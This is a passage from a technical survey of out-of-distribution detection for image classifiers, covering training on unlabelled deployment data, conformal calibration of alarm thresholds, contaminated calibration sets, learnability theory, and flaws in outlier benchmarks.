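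An average loss of about one point on far outliers is still small, given that the developer doesn't have to collect any outliers. But the method requires retraining. It also requires training images that somebody has already sorted into classes, because the in/out labels come from hiding a class. If the training data have no classes, as with the ordinary requests in Bai and colleagues' experiment, there is no class to hide in step 1, and the developer would first need some other meaningful way to divide the data.

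### Unlabelled inputs from deployment

A system in use collects real outliers whether or not anyone labels them. Katz-Samuels, Nakhleh and colleagues (2022), in *Training OOD Detectors in their Natural Habitats*, train a detector on this mixture with a method called WOODS. They assume that a fraction $\pi$ of the deployment inputs are outliers and the rest come from the same source as the training data:

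$$P_{\text{wild}} = (1 - \pi)\,P_{\text{in}} + \pi\,P_{\text{out}}.$$

The detector should flag as many deployment inputs as possible, subject to two limits. It may flag at most a fraction $\alpha$ of the original training images (5% in the experiments), and the classifier has to stay about as accurate as before.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 deployment inputs are outliers, and that two detectors each have a 5% false-alarm rate. Each flags about 45 of the 900 normal inputs. If one also catches 90 outliers and the other catches 50, they raise about 135 and 95 alarms respectively. The developer can therefore tell which detector is better by counting alarms, without knowing which of them are real. The false-alarm rate must be limited, because otherwise a detector that flagged every input would rank highest.

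The comparison gets harder when outliers are rare. With 10 outliers among 1,000 inputs, catching nine instead of five adds four alarms, while the number of false alarms varies by about seven by chance. Katz-Samuels and colleagues prove a bound on how far the trained detector falls short of the best possible one. The bound contains the factor $1/\pi$, where $\pi$ is the fraction of inputs that are outliers, so the developer needs more data for the same guarantee when outliers are rarer.

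WOODS turns the counting rule into a training loss. It computes $E(x) = -\log \sum_k e^{z_k(x)}$ from the logits and flags an input when $E(x)$ is positive. $E(x)$ is low when at least one logit is large. Training starts from a trained classifier and adjusts all its weights, so WOODS still needs class labels for the in-distribution data.

In the main experiment, the in-distribution data were CIFAR-100, and outliers made up 10% of the deployment data. When the test outliers came from the same dataset as those in the deployment data, WOODS detected an average of 88.5% of them across five datasets, with a 5% false alarm rate. The Mahalanobis distance, which used no deployment data, detected 40.4%. Ordinary outlier exposure, which treats every deployment input as an outlier, detected 81.1%.

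The advantage depends on future outliers resembling those in the deployment data. When the deployment data contained a varied collection of random images instead of the test outliers, the average detection rate fell to 45.7%. The detection rate for house numbers was 99.5% when the deployment data contained house numbers, but 28.3% when they contained the random images, below the 42.5% achieved with the Mahalanobis distance. The developer also has to run the system without this detector while collecting the first batch of data.

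WOODS doesn't completely avoid in/out labels either. Katz-Samuels and colleagues tried several values for two training settings and used separate sets of in-distribution images and outliers for validation. A developer with only an unlabelled mixture would have to fix these settings in advance or compare them by counting alarms on fresh deployment data.

In *How Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, Du, Fang and colleagues (2024) present SAL, a method that first picks out the deployment inputs that look most like outliers and then trains a classifier to separate them from the labelled in-distribution data. They prove that the first step makes few mistakes under their assumptions, and use this to bound the classifier's error. The candidates are only presumed to be outliers, with labels assigned by an algorithm, and outliers that the first step misses don't help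 to train the classifier.

These tests simulate deployment by mixing datasets. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), a recent evaluation on photographs for diagnosing plant disease, also does this, and describes WOODS as making the most realistic assumption of the methods it covers. The evaluation's simulated deployment data combine unlabelled plant images with outliers from ImageNet-O. Real deployment data would also contain inputs that fit neither group neatly, such as a known plant photographed in bad light.

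WOODS has no way to recognise such inputs as acceptable. Its objective rewards flagging anything in deployment that differs from the training data, whether the difference is a change of lighting or a new species. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2023) tested a version of WOODS on a mixture of ordinary handwritten digits, corrupted digits and pictures of clothing. The resulting classifier correctly identified 97.9% of ordinary digits but only 88.1% of corrupted ones. Some of that gap may be because corrupted digits are harder to read. But a developer who wants the system to keep reading them has to specify that they count as "in", because unlabelled data doesn't contain that information.

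## Setting the alarm threshold from in-distribution data

The developer must decide how high a detector's score has to be to raise an alarm. To choose a threshold with a given false-alarm rate, the developer needs only a calibration set of in-distribution examples that weren't used in training, without class labels or known outliers. The score may depend on class labels, as the Mahalanobis distance does, but setting the threshold requires no additional labels.

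### Why training examples set the threshold too low

If a developer who is short of data reuses the training examples to set the threshold, the detector can flag too many new images. The nearest-neighbour score with $k = 1$ is the most extreme case. Every training image is its own nearest stored neighbour, so all the training scores are 0, and a threshold of 0 flags practically every new image.

The Mahalanobis distance has a milder version of the same problem. Suppose a developer fits a single Gaussian to $N$ training examples with $d$ features. The average squared distance of these examples from their own mean is exactly $d$, because the covariance comes from the same examples. If the features really are Gaussian, the average for new examples from the same source is

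$$\frac{(N+1)\,d}{N - d - 2}.$$

With 512 features and 1,000 training examples, the average score is 512 on the training examples and about 1,055 on new inputs, so a threshold set from the training scores would flag nearly every new input. With 50,000 training examples, the average on new inputs is only about 517. But the network has also adapted its weights to the training images, which this calculation leaves out.

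*Dimension-Calibrated Unexplained Mass* (2026) used training scores from tables of numbers to set thresholds with a target of 1% false alarms. On new data, the false alarm rate was between 0.96% and 1.14% for four datasets with few features, but it rose above the target for the two datasets with the most features.

### Conformal p-values

Conformal methods compare a new input with held-out examples to turn any score into a decision with a known error rate. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) works out what they can guarantee for outlier detection. Let $X_1, \dots, X_n$ be the calibration examples. The conformal p-value of a new input $x$ is

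$$p(x) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : S(X_i) \geq S(x)\}}{n+1},$$

where $\#$ counts the calibration examples that score at least as high as $x$. The detector raises an alarm when $p(x) \leq \alpha$, for instance with $\alpha = 5\%$.

With 199 calibration examples, the condition is $(1 + \#)/200 \leq 0.05$, so the detector raises an alarm when at most 9 calibration scores are at least as high as the new one. The threshold is therefore the tenth-highest calibration score. The 1 in the numerator counts the new input itself, so the smallest possible p-value with $n$ calibration examples is $1/(n+1)$. A detector therefore needs at least 19 calibration examples to be able to raise an alarm at the 5% level.

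The guarantee relies on *exchangeability*, which means that the joint distribution of the calibration examples and the new input doesn't depend on their order. Independent draws from one source are exchangeable, but measurements from a slowly ageing sensor are not, because they drift over time.

The proof is short. Write $S_1, \dots, S_n$ for the calibration scores and $S_{n+1}$ for the score of a new in-distribution input. Let $R_i$ be the number of these $n+1$ scores that are at least as high as $S_i$, including $S_i$ itself. The new input's p-value is $R_{n+1}/(n+1)$, so it causes an alarm when $R_{n+1} \leq \ell$, where $\ell$ is $\alpha(n+1)$ rounded down. At most $\ell$ of the scores can satisfy $R_i \leq \ell$, because the lowest of them has all the others at or above it. By exchangeability, each of the $n+1$ inputs is equally likely to be among them. Hence

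$$P(\text{false alarm}) \leq \frac{\ell}{n+1} \leq \alpha.$$

The proof holds however the score works, and even if it is a poor one, provided the developer finishes fitting and tuning it before calibrating it. Hsu and colleagues, for example, choose ODIN's perturbation size using a set of in-distribution images. If those images were also used for calibration, they would have influenced the score but the new input would not have, so the symmetry would no longer hold.

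Setting examples aside for calibration leaves fewer for fitting the detector, which is a problem when data is scarce. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach, 2026) describes a compromise based on cross-validation. The developer divides the data into, say, ten parts, fits the detector ten times with a different part left out each time, and scores each part with the detector fitted without it. Every example is then used for both fitting and calibration, but the exact guarantee above no longer applies.

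### The false-alarm rate for one calibration set

The 5% is an average over calibration sets as well as over new inputs. A developer has only one calibration set, and its tenth-highest score may happen to be too low or too high. Bates and colleagues give the distribution of the true false-alarm rate for a score without ties:

$$\text{Beta}(\ell,\; n+1-\ell).$$

With 199 calibration examples and a 5% target, the true false-alarm rate follows a Beta(10, 190) distribution, with a mean of 5% and a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points. About 46% of calibration sets give a true rate above 5%, and about 10% give a rate above 7%. With 1,999 examples, the standard deviation is 0.5 points. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024) checked the formula on 53 separate calibration sets of 10,000 house-number images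 each, and the false-alarm rates closely followed the predicted distribution.

The relative spread is roughly $1/\sqrt{n\alpha}$, where $n\alpha$ is the expected number of calibration examples above the threshold. For the same relative accuracy, a developer who wants 1% false alarms needs about five times as many examples as one who accepts 5%.

A stricter threshold can protect against an unlucky calibration set. Suppose a detector with 199 calibration examples raises an alarm only when at most 5 of their scores, instead of 9, are as high as the new input's. The true false-alarm rate then stays at or below 5% for about 94% of calibration sets. The average rate falls to 3%, but the detector also catches fewer outliers. *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection* (2026) uses this kind of threshold for inspecting manufactured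 parts, and notes that 150 normal images can't give 95% confidence in a false-alarm rate of 1% or less. Even a threshold at the highest of the 150 scores leaves a 22% chance ($0.99^{150}$) that the true rate is above 1%. The developer would need at least 299 images for 95% confidence.

This adjustment works for one threshold chosen in advance. Bates and colleagues also derive a correction that holds at every threshold at once for at least 90% of calibration sets. With 1,000 calibration examples, it raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038.

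### What a 5% false-alarm rate leaves open

Suppose that 1% of inputs are outliers and the detector catches 90% of them. Out of 10,000 inputs, 100 are outliers, and 90 of these raise an alarm. So do 5% of the 9,900 in-distribution inputs, which makes 495 false alarms. Only 90 of the 585 alarms, about 15%, are real, even though the detector is performing exactly as specified. In general, if outliers make up a fraction $\pi$ of the inputs and the detector catches a fraction $d$ of them, the share of real alarms is

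$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1 - \pi)\,\alpha}.$$

For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.9% while the detector still caught 90% of the outliers. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms, but it generally also reduces the share of outliers caught.

The guarantee doesn't cover the share of outliers caught, and measuring that share requires known outliers. A detector that gives every input a random score satisfies the guarantee but catches only 5% of outliers. Real scores can do almost as badly. *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* (Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak, 2024) cites results from the OpenOOD benchmark in which detectors with a 5% false-alarm rate missed between 60% and 96% of outliers.

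### Many inputs at once

A developer can directly control the expected share of false alarms among all alarms, which statisticians call the *false discovery rate*. The standard tool is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It sorts the p-values of a batch of $m$ inputs from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th p-value is at most $k\alpha/m$, and flags the first $k$ inputs. A cut-off of $t$ produces at most about $mt$ false alarms, so if it produces $k$ alarms in total, the share that are false is at most about $mt/k$. The procedure keeps this ratio at or below $\alpha$, and the developer doesn't need to know how common outliers are.

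All the p-values share one calibration set, so they are not independent. Bates and colleagues prove that the procedure still works, though again only on average over calibration sets. Hennhöfer and colleagues ran a demonstration on sensor data from the space shuttle, with 1,000 calibration examples and a target of 20%. In that demonstration, 18% of alarms were false and the detector caught 99% of the anomalies.

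The procedure needs a large calibration set when outliers are rare. Suppose at most 10% of the alarms on the 10,000 inputs above should be false. With 199 calibration examples, the smallest possible p-value is 0.005. Even this strictest cut-off would produce about 50 false alarms, so the procedure would need 500 alarms in total to stay within the target. There are only 100 outliers, so it would normally flag nothing. With 1,999 examples, the strictest cut-off would produce about five false alarms, so the procedure would need only 50 alarms. It can reach that number if about half the outliers score higher than every calibration example.

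Other ways of combining p-values do go wrong because the p-values share a calibration set. Fisher's combination test adds up the logarithms of the p-values to check whether a batch contains any outliers. Bates and colleagues show that when the batch is three times as large as the calibration set, and both are large, the test wrongly reports outliers 20.5% of the time at a nominal error rate of 5%. For one calibration set in ten, the error rate is above 71%. They also derive a corrected version.

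*Conformalized Tree-Based Gradient Ensembles for Out-of-Distribution Detection and Plausible Recourse* (2026) notes that when several detectors run side by side, calibration controls false alarms for each detector separately, not for the combination. If two detectors each have a 5% false-alarm rate and either can raise the alarm, the combined rate can be as high as 10%. The developer can avoid this by merging the scores into one and calibrating that score.

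### Outliers in the calibration set

So far, every calibration example has been in-distribution. If a few outliers get in unnoticed, they tend to have the highest scores and push the threshold up. Suppose that 5 of the 199 examples are outliers that score above everything else. The detector still raises an alarm when at most 9 calibration scores are as high as the new one, but the outliers account for 5 of those 9, so at most 4 of the remaining 194 scores can be as high. The false-alarm rate falls to 5/195, or 2.6%.

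This failure makes the detector miss outliers, but it can look like an improvement because the detector also produces fewer false alarms than planned. Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025) measured this in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, using CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data, six outlier datasets and a nearest-neighbour score. The table gives averages for a target of 1% false alarms, with the number of outliers caught shown relative to the number caught using the contaminated calibration set.

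| Calibration set | False alarms, 3% contamination | Outliers caught, 3% contamination | False alarms, 5% contamination | Outliers caught, 5% contamination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As collected | 0.5% | 1 | 0.4% | 1 |
| Highest-scoring 3% or 5% removed | 2.7% | 2.79 | 3.6% | 4.16 |
| Highest-scoring 50 labelled, outliers among them removed | 1.0% | 1.52 | 0.8% | 1.79 |
| All outliers removed | 1.0% | 1.55 | 0.9% | 1.96 |

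When 5% of the calibration set is outliers, the detector catches only about half as many outliers as it would with a clean set. Deleting the highest-scoring examples without checking them also removes ordinary examples, which raises the false alarm rate to several times the target. Having a person label the 50 highest-scoring examples restores most of the lost detections. This requires in/out labels, but only for data the developer already has, so nobody needs to find new outliers.

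The choice of which examples to label matters a great deal. Bashari and colleagues also tried labelling 50 examples at random and calibrating only on the clean ones. This detector detected no outliers, because calibrating on 50 examples can't give a p-value below 1/51, or about 2%.

Contamination could also raise the false-alarm rate if the outliers score *lower* than ordinary inputs and pull the threshold down. Bashari and colleagues consider this uncommon in practice, but outliers can score lower, as with the autoencoder that rated house numbers as more typical than its own training images.

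### When in-distribution data change

A rise in alarms can mean either that ordinary inputs no longer resemble the calibration set or that there are more outliers. In the example with 1% outliers, 5.85% of all inputs raise an alarm. If that figure climbs to 10%, the share of outliers may have grown to 5.9%, or the false-alarm rate may have grown to 9.2%. Somebody has to label a sample of the flagged inputs to find out which it is.

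The mismatch may exist from the first day. *Full-conformal novelty detection* (2025) gives the example of detecting malicious prompts to a language model. A developer can be sure that sample prompts are harmless by collecting them from a selected group of people, but the general public may phrase harmless prompts differently.

If the developer knows how the two populations differ, the calibration examples can get weights. An example of a kind that is twice as common in deployment as in the calibration set counts double, and the p-value becomes

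$$p(x) = \frac{w(x) + \sum_{i:\,S(X_i) \geq S(x)} w(X_i)}{w(x) + \sum_i w(X_i)},$$

where $w$ is the ratio of the two frequencies. This remedy is weakest for the inputs that need it most. If a new input is of a kind that was rare in the calibration set, its own weight is large and puts a floor under its p-value. With 199 examples of weight 1 and a new input of weight 20, the p-value is at least 20/219, or 9%, so the input can't raise an alarm at 5% however strange it is. *Between Resolution Collapse and Variance Inflation* (2026) describes this problem and finds that the usual way around it, adding randomness to the p-value, makes the decisions inconsistent.

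When nobody knows how the data will change, the developer can monitor the p-values over time. *WATCH* (2025) does this with weighted p-values, adapting to mild changes and raising an alarm for severe ones. After a severe change the developer needs a new calibration set, and *Breakpoint based online anomaly detection* (2024) points out that collecting one can take a long time.

A less visible problem is that the true false-alarm rate can vary far more than the Beta distribution predicts when calibration examples resemble each other. A hundred photographs of one batch of parts, for example, contain less information than a hundred photographs of different batches. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) calibrates on whole episodes instead of individual steps of a robot's movement. A large calibration set does not prevent the problem by itself. *DANTE* (2026), a system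 that looks for unusual signals in gravitational-wave data, took its threshold from 150,000 normal segments covering about 50 days. If the segments were independent, the false-alarm rate would be accurate to within a few hundredths of a percentage point, but the paper states that its threshold fixes the rate only on the calibration sample.

### Labels gathered after deployment

When an alarm sends an input to an expert, the expert's verdict is an in/out label. Vishwakarma and colleagues use these labels to control the share of outliers *missed*, which in-distribution data alone can't do. (They call it the false positive rate, because they count in-distribution inputs as positive.)

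At first the system sends every input to the expert. Once it has a threshold, the expert labels every flagged input and a random 20% of the others. Each outlier in this random sample counts as five, since the expert sees only about one in five of the unflagged inputs. If the expert finds 40 outliers among the flagged inputs and 2 in the random sample, the system estimates that it missed 10 of 50 outliers, or 20%. It can make the same estimate for any other threshold. It then picks the highest threshold at which the estimate plus a safety margin is at most 5%, because a higher threshold flags fewer inputs.

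The margin has to hold at every threshold and every moment, since the system keeps updating. While the expert still sees everything, the version in the experiments is

$$0.5\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln \ln (0.75N) + \ln 5}{N}},$$

where $N$ is the number of outliers found so far. It falls to 5 percentage points at about 330 outliers, so the system can't let a single input through unchecked before then. In a simulation where 20% of inputs were outliers, the first usable threshold came after 1,770 inputs on average. With 2.5% outliers it took 14,167. Both figures correspond to about 354 outliers, so at 1% the expert would have to examine some 35,000 inputs first.

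The proof uses a larger margin than the experiments. Vishwakarma and colleagues found that margin too pessimistic in practice and chose the constants above by simulation. The experiments kept the share of missed outliers below 5%, but because they used the smaller margin, they don't directly test the proven guarantee.

If new kinds of outlier appear, the old labels give the wrong estimate, and the system can miss more than 5% of outliers until it has collected enough new labels. Using only the most recent labels speeds up the adjustment but widens the margin. The safest response to a clear violation in the estimate is to discard all the labels and send everything to the expert again.

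The method does not control the false-alarm rate. With a poor score, a threshold that misses at most 5% of outliers may flag most ordinary inputs. *ASAT* (Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak, 2025) therefore also uses the labels to retrain the score, with a small network on top of the classifier's features. On CIFAR-10, starting from a score based on the logits, this increased the share of ordinary inputs that passed without an alarm by more than 40%, while the share of missed outliers stayed below 5%.

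The retrained score is also more specialised. When the outliers changed from photographs of scenes to CIFAR-100 images, ASAT at first missed more of them than a system that kept its original score, but it soon recovered. Yamada and colleagues assume that the expert is always right. They tested only new kinds of content, not blurred or noisy images of known classes.

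## Measuring how many outliers a detector catches

The detection rate, unlike the false-alarm rate, depends on the outliers, so to determine it a developer needs either examples of outliers or an assumption about them.

Any useful detector accepts some inputs. If a source produces outliers only among those inputs, the detector catches none of them, however carefully the developer set the threshold. In the two-class example in the plane, the point (2,0) scores below the threshold for 5% false alarms, so the detection rate is zero for a source whose outliers all lie very close to that point. The in-distribution data don't show whether such a source exists.

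### Every score has a blind spot

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, prove a version of this argument that holds even if the developer knows the exact probability distribution of the in-distribution data. For practically any score, there is an outlier source for which the detection rate equals the false-alarm rate at every threshold, so the AUROC is 50%.

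The proof constructs a source with the same distribution of scores as in-distribution data, but a different distribution of inputs among those that share a score. This only requires that different inputs can have the same score, which is nearly always true because a score is a single number and an image consists of thousands.

In their example, the in-distribution data have two independent Gaussian features with mean 0 and variance 1, and the score is the squared distance from the mean, $x_1^2 + x_2^2$, or any score that ranks inputs the same way. Each outlier is an in-distribution point moved onto the diagonal line $x_1 = x_2$ without changing its distance from the mean. The outliers all lie on one line, but their scores have exactly the same distribution as the in-distribution scores.

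A different score, $S(x) = -|x_1 - x_2|$, would catch them, because it gives every point on the diagonal the highest possible score, 0. But it can't detect outliers from a source that adds 10 to both features of an in-distribution point, because the difference between the features stays the same. The squared distance does detect these outliers, since its average rises from 2 to 202.

Knowing the in-distribution data better doesn't necessarily improve outlier detection either. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath treated a generative model of CIFAR-10 images as the true source of in-distribution data, so that they knew the exact probability density of every image. Using this density to detect photographs of celebrities as outliers gave an AUROC of 96%. A second model, trained only briefly on samples from the first, gave 98%, because its errors happened to lower the density of the celebrity photographs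 more than that of the in-distribution images.

### When detection is learnable

Real outliers aren't chosen to exploit a detector's blind spot. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath themselves consider it reasonable, though "untestable", to assume that CIFAR-10 images and house numbers don't overlap, since nobody would expect to draw a house number from the source of CIFAR-10 even after infinitely many draws.

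If no outlier could also be an ordinary input, the exact density of ordinary inputs would detect every outlier, because it would be zero for all of them. An estimated density may still fail badly. Suppose there are a million equally likely ordinary inputs and 10,000 possible outliers, and a model wrongly assigns 1% of the probability to the outliers, spread evenly. Each outlier then has a probability of 1 in a million and each ordinary input 0.99 in a million, so the model ranks every outlier as more normal than every ordinary input. The average log-probability of ordinary inputs falls only from −13.82 to −13.83, so a developer who checked the model on held-out in-distribution data would hardly notice the error.

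Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) extend their 2022 conference paper in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* and ask which assumptions are enough to make detection *learnable*. They call detection learnable for a set of possible in-distribution and outlier sources if some algorithm, trained only on in-distribution examples, gets arbitrarily close to the lowest error its family of detectors allows. The number of examples it needs must not depend on which of these sources it faces.

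With no restriction on the sources, detection isn't learnable for any family that offers a real choice between detectors. Fang and colleagues show that for fully connected networks, ruling out overlap between ordinary data and outliers makes detection learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. In that case, a sufficiently flexible detector can memorise the training examples and flag everything else, since it will eventually have seen nearly everything that ordinary data contain. Digital images satisfy this condition, but a CIFAR image has 3,072 colour values with 256 levels each. That allows about $10^{7398}$ different images, so the result gives no practical assurance that detection will work.

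A more useful condition applies when there are finitely many possible in-distribution sources. Detection is then learnable exactly when, for each in-distribution source, a single detector can be close to the best possible both on that source and on *every* outlier source that might occur with it. In the plane, a single detector can handle outliers near both (2,0) and (0,2). If outliers might also be spread over the same area as one of the classes, no detector can satisfy the condition, because it would have to flag that area to catch the outliers and accept it to avoid false alarms.

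Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, relax the definition by letting the number of examples depend on the sources. They find that the absence of overlap is still not enough. Any finite training set has gaps between its points, and an outlier source could lie in one of them. Further assumptions can rule this out:

| Assumption, in addition to no overlap | Learnable if the number of examples may depend on the sources | Learnable with one number of examples for all sources |
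|---|---|---|
| None | no | no |
| A minimum gap between in-distribution data and outliers | yes | yes, if the in-distribution data lie in a region of limited size |
| A smooth density for either the in-distribution data or the outliers | yes | yes, with the same limit on size |
| In-distribution data fill a convex region, with two or more features | no | no |
| The same, and the in-distribution data have a density | yes | no |

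The algorithm for the second row accepts any input within a distance $\tau$ of a training example and flags the rest. If outliers are always more than $\tau$ away from in-distribution data, it never misses one. It uses the nearest-neighbour score with $k = 1$, but its threshold comes from this assumption about outliers instead of a calibration set. False alarms become rarer as the training examples fill the in-distribution region.

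Guaranteeing coverage can take a very large number of examples. One way is to divide the region into cells small enough that any two points in a cell are within $\tau$ of each other, and collect one example from each cell. If every feature ranges from 0 to 1 and $\tau$ is 0.5, this takes 9 examples with two features and about 282 million with ten.

Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may work in practice because real data and the benchmarks have "certain good properties", such as a gap between inliers and outliers. But a gap between kinds of object doesn't guarantee a gap between their features. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and used dogs as outliers. Detecting the dogs by Mahalanobis distance gave an AUROC of only 53.7%, because their features largely overlapped with those of cats.

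Even where the features differ, which directions are useful depends on the outliers. For four networks trained on ImageNet, Li and colleagues chose the number of feature directions that worked best for a known outlier dataset, which raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average. But the directions they chose for one dataset of new object classes made detection worse on textures and on photographs of plants. It is fair to reply that real outliers aren't arbitrary, but a developer who relies on this has to specify what they are like, and in-distribution data can't confirm that the specification is right.

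### What a labelled test set can establish

The alternative to an assumption is a test set with in/out labels. Suppose a detector catches all 30 outliers in a test. If its true miss rate were 10%, the chance of this would be $0.9^{30}$, or about 4%. The developer can therefore be 95% confident that the miss rate is below about 10%. For $n$ outliers, all of them caught, the limit is

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

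Showing with 95% confidence that a detector misses fewer than 1% of outliers requires testing it on at least 299 outliers without a miss. If it misses 3 of 30, the 95% upper limit on its miss rate is about 24%.

A cruder formula covers any result. As Urrea-Castaño, Segura-Kunsagi and colleagues (2025), in *DCV-ROOD Evaluation Framework*, explain for test sets in general, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the difference between the measured and the true error rate. With probability at least $1-\delta$, it is no larger than

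$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With 30 outliers and 95% confidence, this is 25 percentage points. Getting it down to 5 points takes 738 outliers.

These limits assume that the outliers are independent draws from one source, so 30 frames of the same video don't count as 30 independent draws. They also assume that the developer finished the detector before the test. If someone tries 20 settings, each with a true miss rate of 10%, and their mistakes are independent, there is a 58% chance that at least one setting catches all 30 outliers.

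The limits apply only to outliers from the same source as the test outliers. A detector that catches 30 of 30 house numbers might catch none of 30 photographs of textures. Accuracy fell sharply in Shafaei and colleagues' tests with a third dataset, which shows that this problem occurs in practice.

Testing on many sources helps, but it doesn't produce a comparable guarantee for new ones. That would require drawing the sources at random from those the system will meet. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) built an outlier test set with 64 classes for *In or Out?*, but they point out that nobody can draw a random sample of the concepts that might turn up. They also tested detectors on artificial images that imitate faults such as a broken camera. Surprisingly many detectors struggled with these supposedly easy images, especially detectors that did well on natural photographs. According to the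 review *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), measured performance depends heavily on the choice of outliers.

### In-distribution objects among the outliers

A test set is also unreliable if its images are wrongly labelled as in- or out-of-distribution. Bitterwolf and colleagues looked for objects from ImageNet-1K's thousand classes in 400 random images from each of twelve outlier datasets that researchers use with it. They set unclear images aside.

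| Outlier dataset | Share of images that show an ImageNet-1K object | Highest detection rate a perfect detector could show |
|---|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% | 43% |
| Species | 57.0% | 46% |
| Textures | 25.6% | 76% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% | 81% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% | 95% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% | 98% |

The last column is calculated from the shares, since a perfect detector with a 5% false-alarm rate flags every real outlier but only about 5% of the in-distribution images mixed in with them.

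Some of these errors affect whole categories, such as the "hayfield" class in Places, because "hay" is an ImageNet-1K class. Other errors come from single images, such as a picture of a zebra in the "striped" class of Textures. Bitterwolf and colleagues count an image as in-distribution if an object from an ImageNet-1K class appears anywhere in it, even in the background. A developer who only cares about the main object would count fewer errors.

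The errors can penalise better classifiers. One image shows a flying fox, which is not an ImageNet-1K class, with oranges in the background. A ViT confidently recognised the oranges, so the test counted the image as a missed outlier. A weaker ResNet-50 classified the image as a squirrel monkey with low confidence, which counted as a success.

In-distribution images in an outlier test set can also make the difference between two detectors look smaller than it is. After Bitterwolf and colleagues removed such images from Species, the share of outliers that a ViT missed fell by 25.6 points with the softmax score and by 33.2 points with the Mahalanobis distance.

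Their replacement, NINCO, has 5,879 images, and they checked each one themselves. They had to decide, for example, that a northern elephant seal doesn't belong to the class "sea lion". *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses NINCO together with ImageNet-OOD, another hand-selected set, which has 31,807 images from 637 classes. Clean labels remove one source of error, but the results still apply only to the classes in the set.

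### Outlier classes that leak into the test

Even with correct labels, a test can be too easy if the detector was trained on the same classes of outliers that appear in the test. Urrea-Castaño and colleagues describe how this happens in cross-validation, which divides the data into several parts and tests on each in turn after training on the rest. If a detector trains on known outliers and the split is random, images of the same outlier class end up in both the training and test sets, so the test measures how well the detector recognises a class it has been trained on.

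They fix this by dividing the two kinds of data differently. Each part gets a representative share of every in-distribution class, but all the images of an outlier class go into the same part. With 40 outlier classes and five parts, every test uses eight outlier classes that the detector hasn't seen.

When classes form a hierarchy, the split also affects how hard the test is. Telling known dog breeds from birds is easier than telling them from an unseen breed such as huskies. The split can also cause false alarms on in-distribution data. If "dog" is a known class but the training part contains no Shih Tzus, the detector may wrongly flag them as outliers, and the test will count these as the detector's errors.

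A detector that doesn't train on outliers still risks leakage if the developer tunes it on labelled outliers, although Urrea-Castaño and colleagues see no risk for such detectors. To avoid this leakage, OpenOOD uses different classes for its validation and test outliers.

### Unusual inputs or wrong outputs

Sometimes the developer doesn't care whether an input is unusual, only whether the system gets it wrong. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that this is the real purpose of a monitor in a safety-critical system. They define the *scope* of a model $f$ as the inputs that it gets right,

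$$D_f = \{x : f(x) = \Omega(x)\},$$

where $\Omega(x)$ is the correct answer, and propose to judge monitors by how well they reject everything outside it. In terms of labels, they want to replace in/out labels with outcome labels.

To measure the difference, they simulated a perfect outlier detector by using the in/out labels as its output. They tested it with two networks and 27 outlier datasets of new classes, altered images (brighter, blurred or pixelated) or adversarial images. With new classes as outliers, the perfect detector missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors in most tests, because it accepted every in-distribution image that the classifier got wrong. With altered and adversarial images, it missed more errors and also rejected many correct answers. For instance, it rejected every image at one level of brightening, although a CIFAR-10 network still classified 80% of them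 correctly.

The 7% depends on how common outliers are in the test. When outliers are rare, even a perfect outlier detector can miss most of a classifier's errors. Suppose a classifier gets 6% of in-distribution inputs wrong and every outlier wrong. If half of all inputs are outliers, a perfect detector misses about 6% of the errors. If only 1% are outliers, 10,000 inputs contain 594 in-distribution errors and 100 outliers, and the detector misses 86% of the errors.

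Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors and found that they ranked differently on outlier detection than on error detection. One way to catch more errors was to leave misclassified training images out when fitting the monitor. For a monitor that accepts inputs within the range of the training features, this raised the share of errors caught from 75% to 77% and barely changed the share of rejections that were justified. The method needs labels for whether the network classified each training image correctly, but not for whether an image is in or out of distribution.

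Recent papers have made similar arguments. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which studies camera-based aircraft landing, adopts the idea of scope and calls outlier detection a rough proxy for errors at best. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) cites several studies in which methods designed to detect outliers generally did worse at detecting failures. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) similarly criticises methods that monitor a whole stream of data, because some of them also raise alarms for harmless changes.

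Li and colleagues accept that a detector's purpose is to find inputs from a different distribution, so their objection to classifier scores is different. A score that perfectly tracked the classifier's errors would satisfy Guérin and colleagues, but it would fail Li and colleagues' test whenever the classifier got an in-distribution image wrong or a restyled image right.

Part of the measurement is easier if the monitor's target is the network's errors rather than outliers. A developer can then use in-distribution data with outcome labels, without any outliers, to estimate how many in-distribution errors the monitor catches. The original problem remains for inputs from a new source, because the monitor could accept every input that the network gets wrong. Measuring how many of those errors it catches requires inputs from that source and someone who knows the right answers. This is easy for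 new object classes, because every answer the network gives is wrong, but someone has to supply the class label for a blurred or restyled image.

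## Scoring a reinforcement learning agent's situation without class labels

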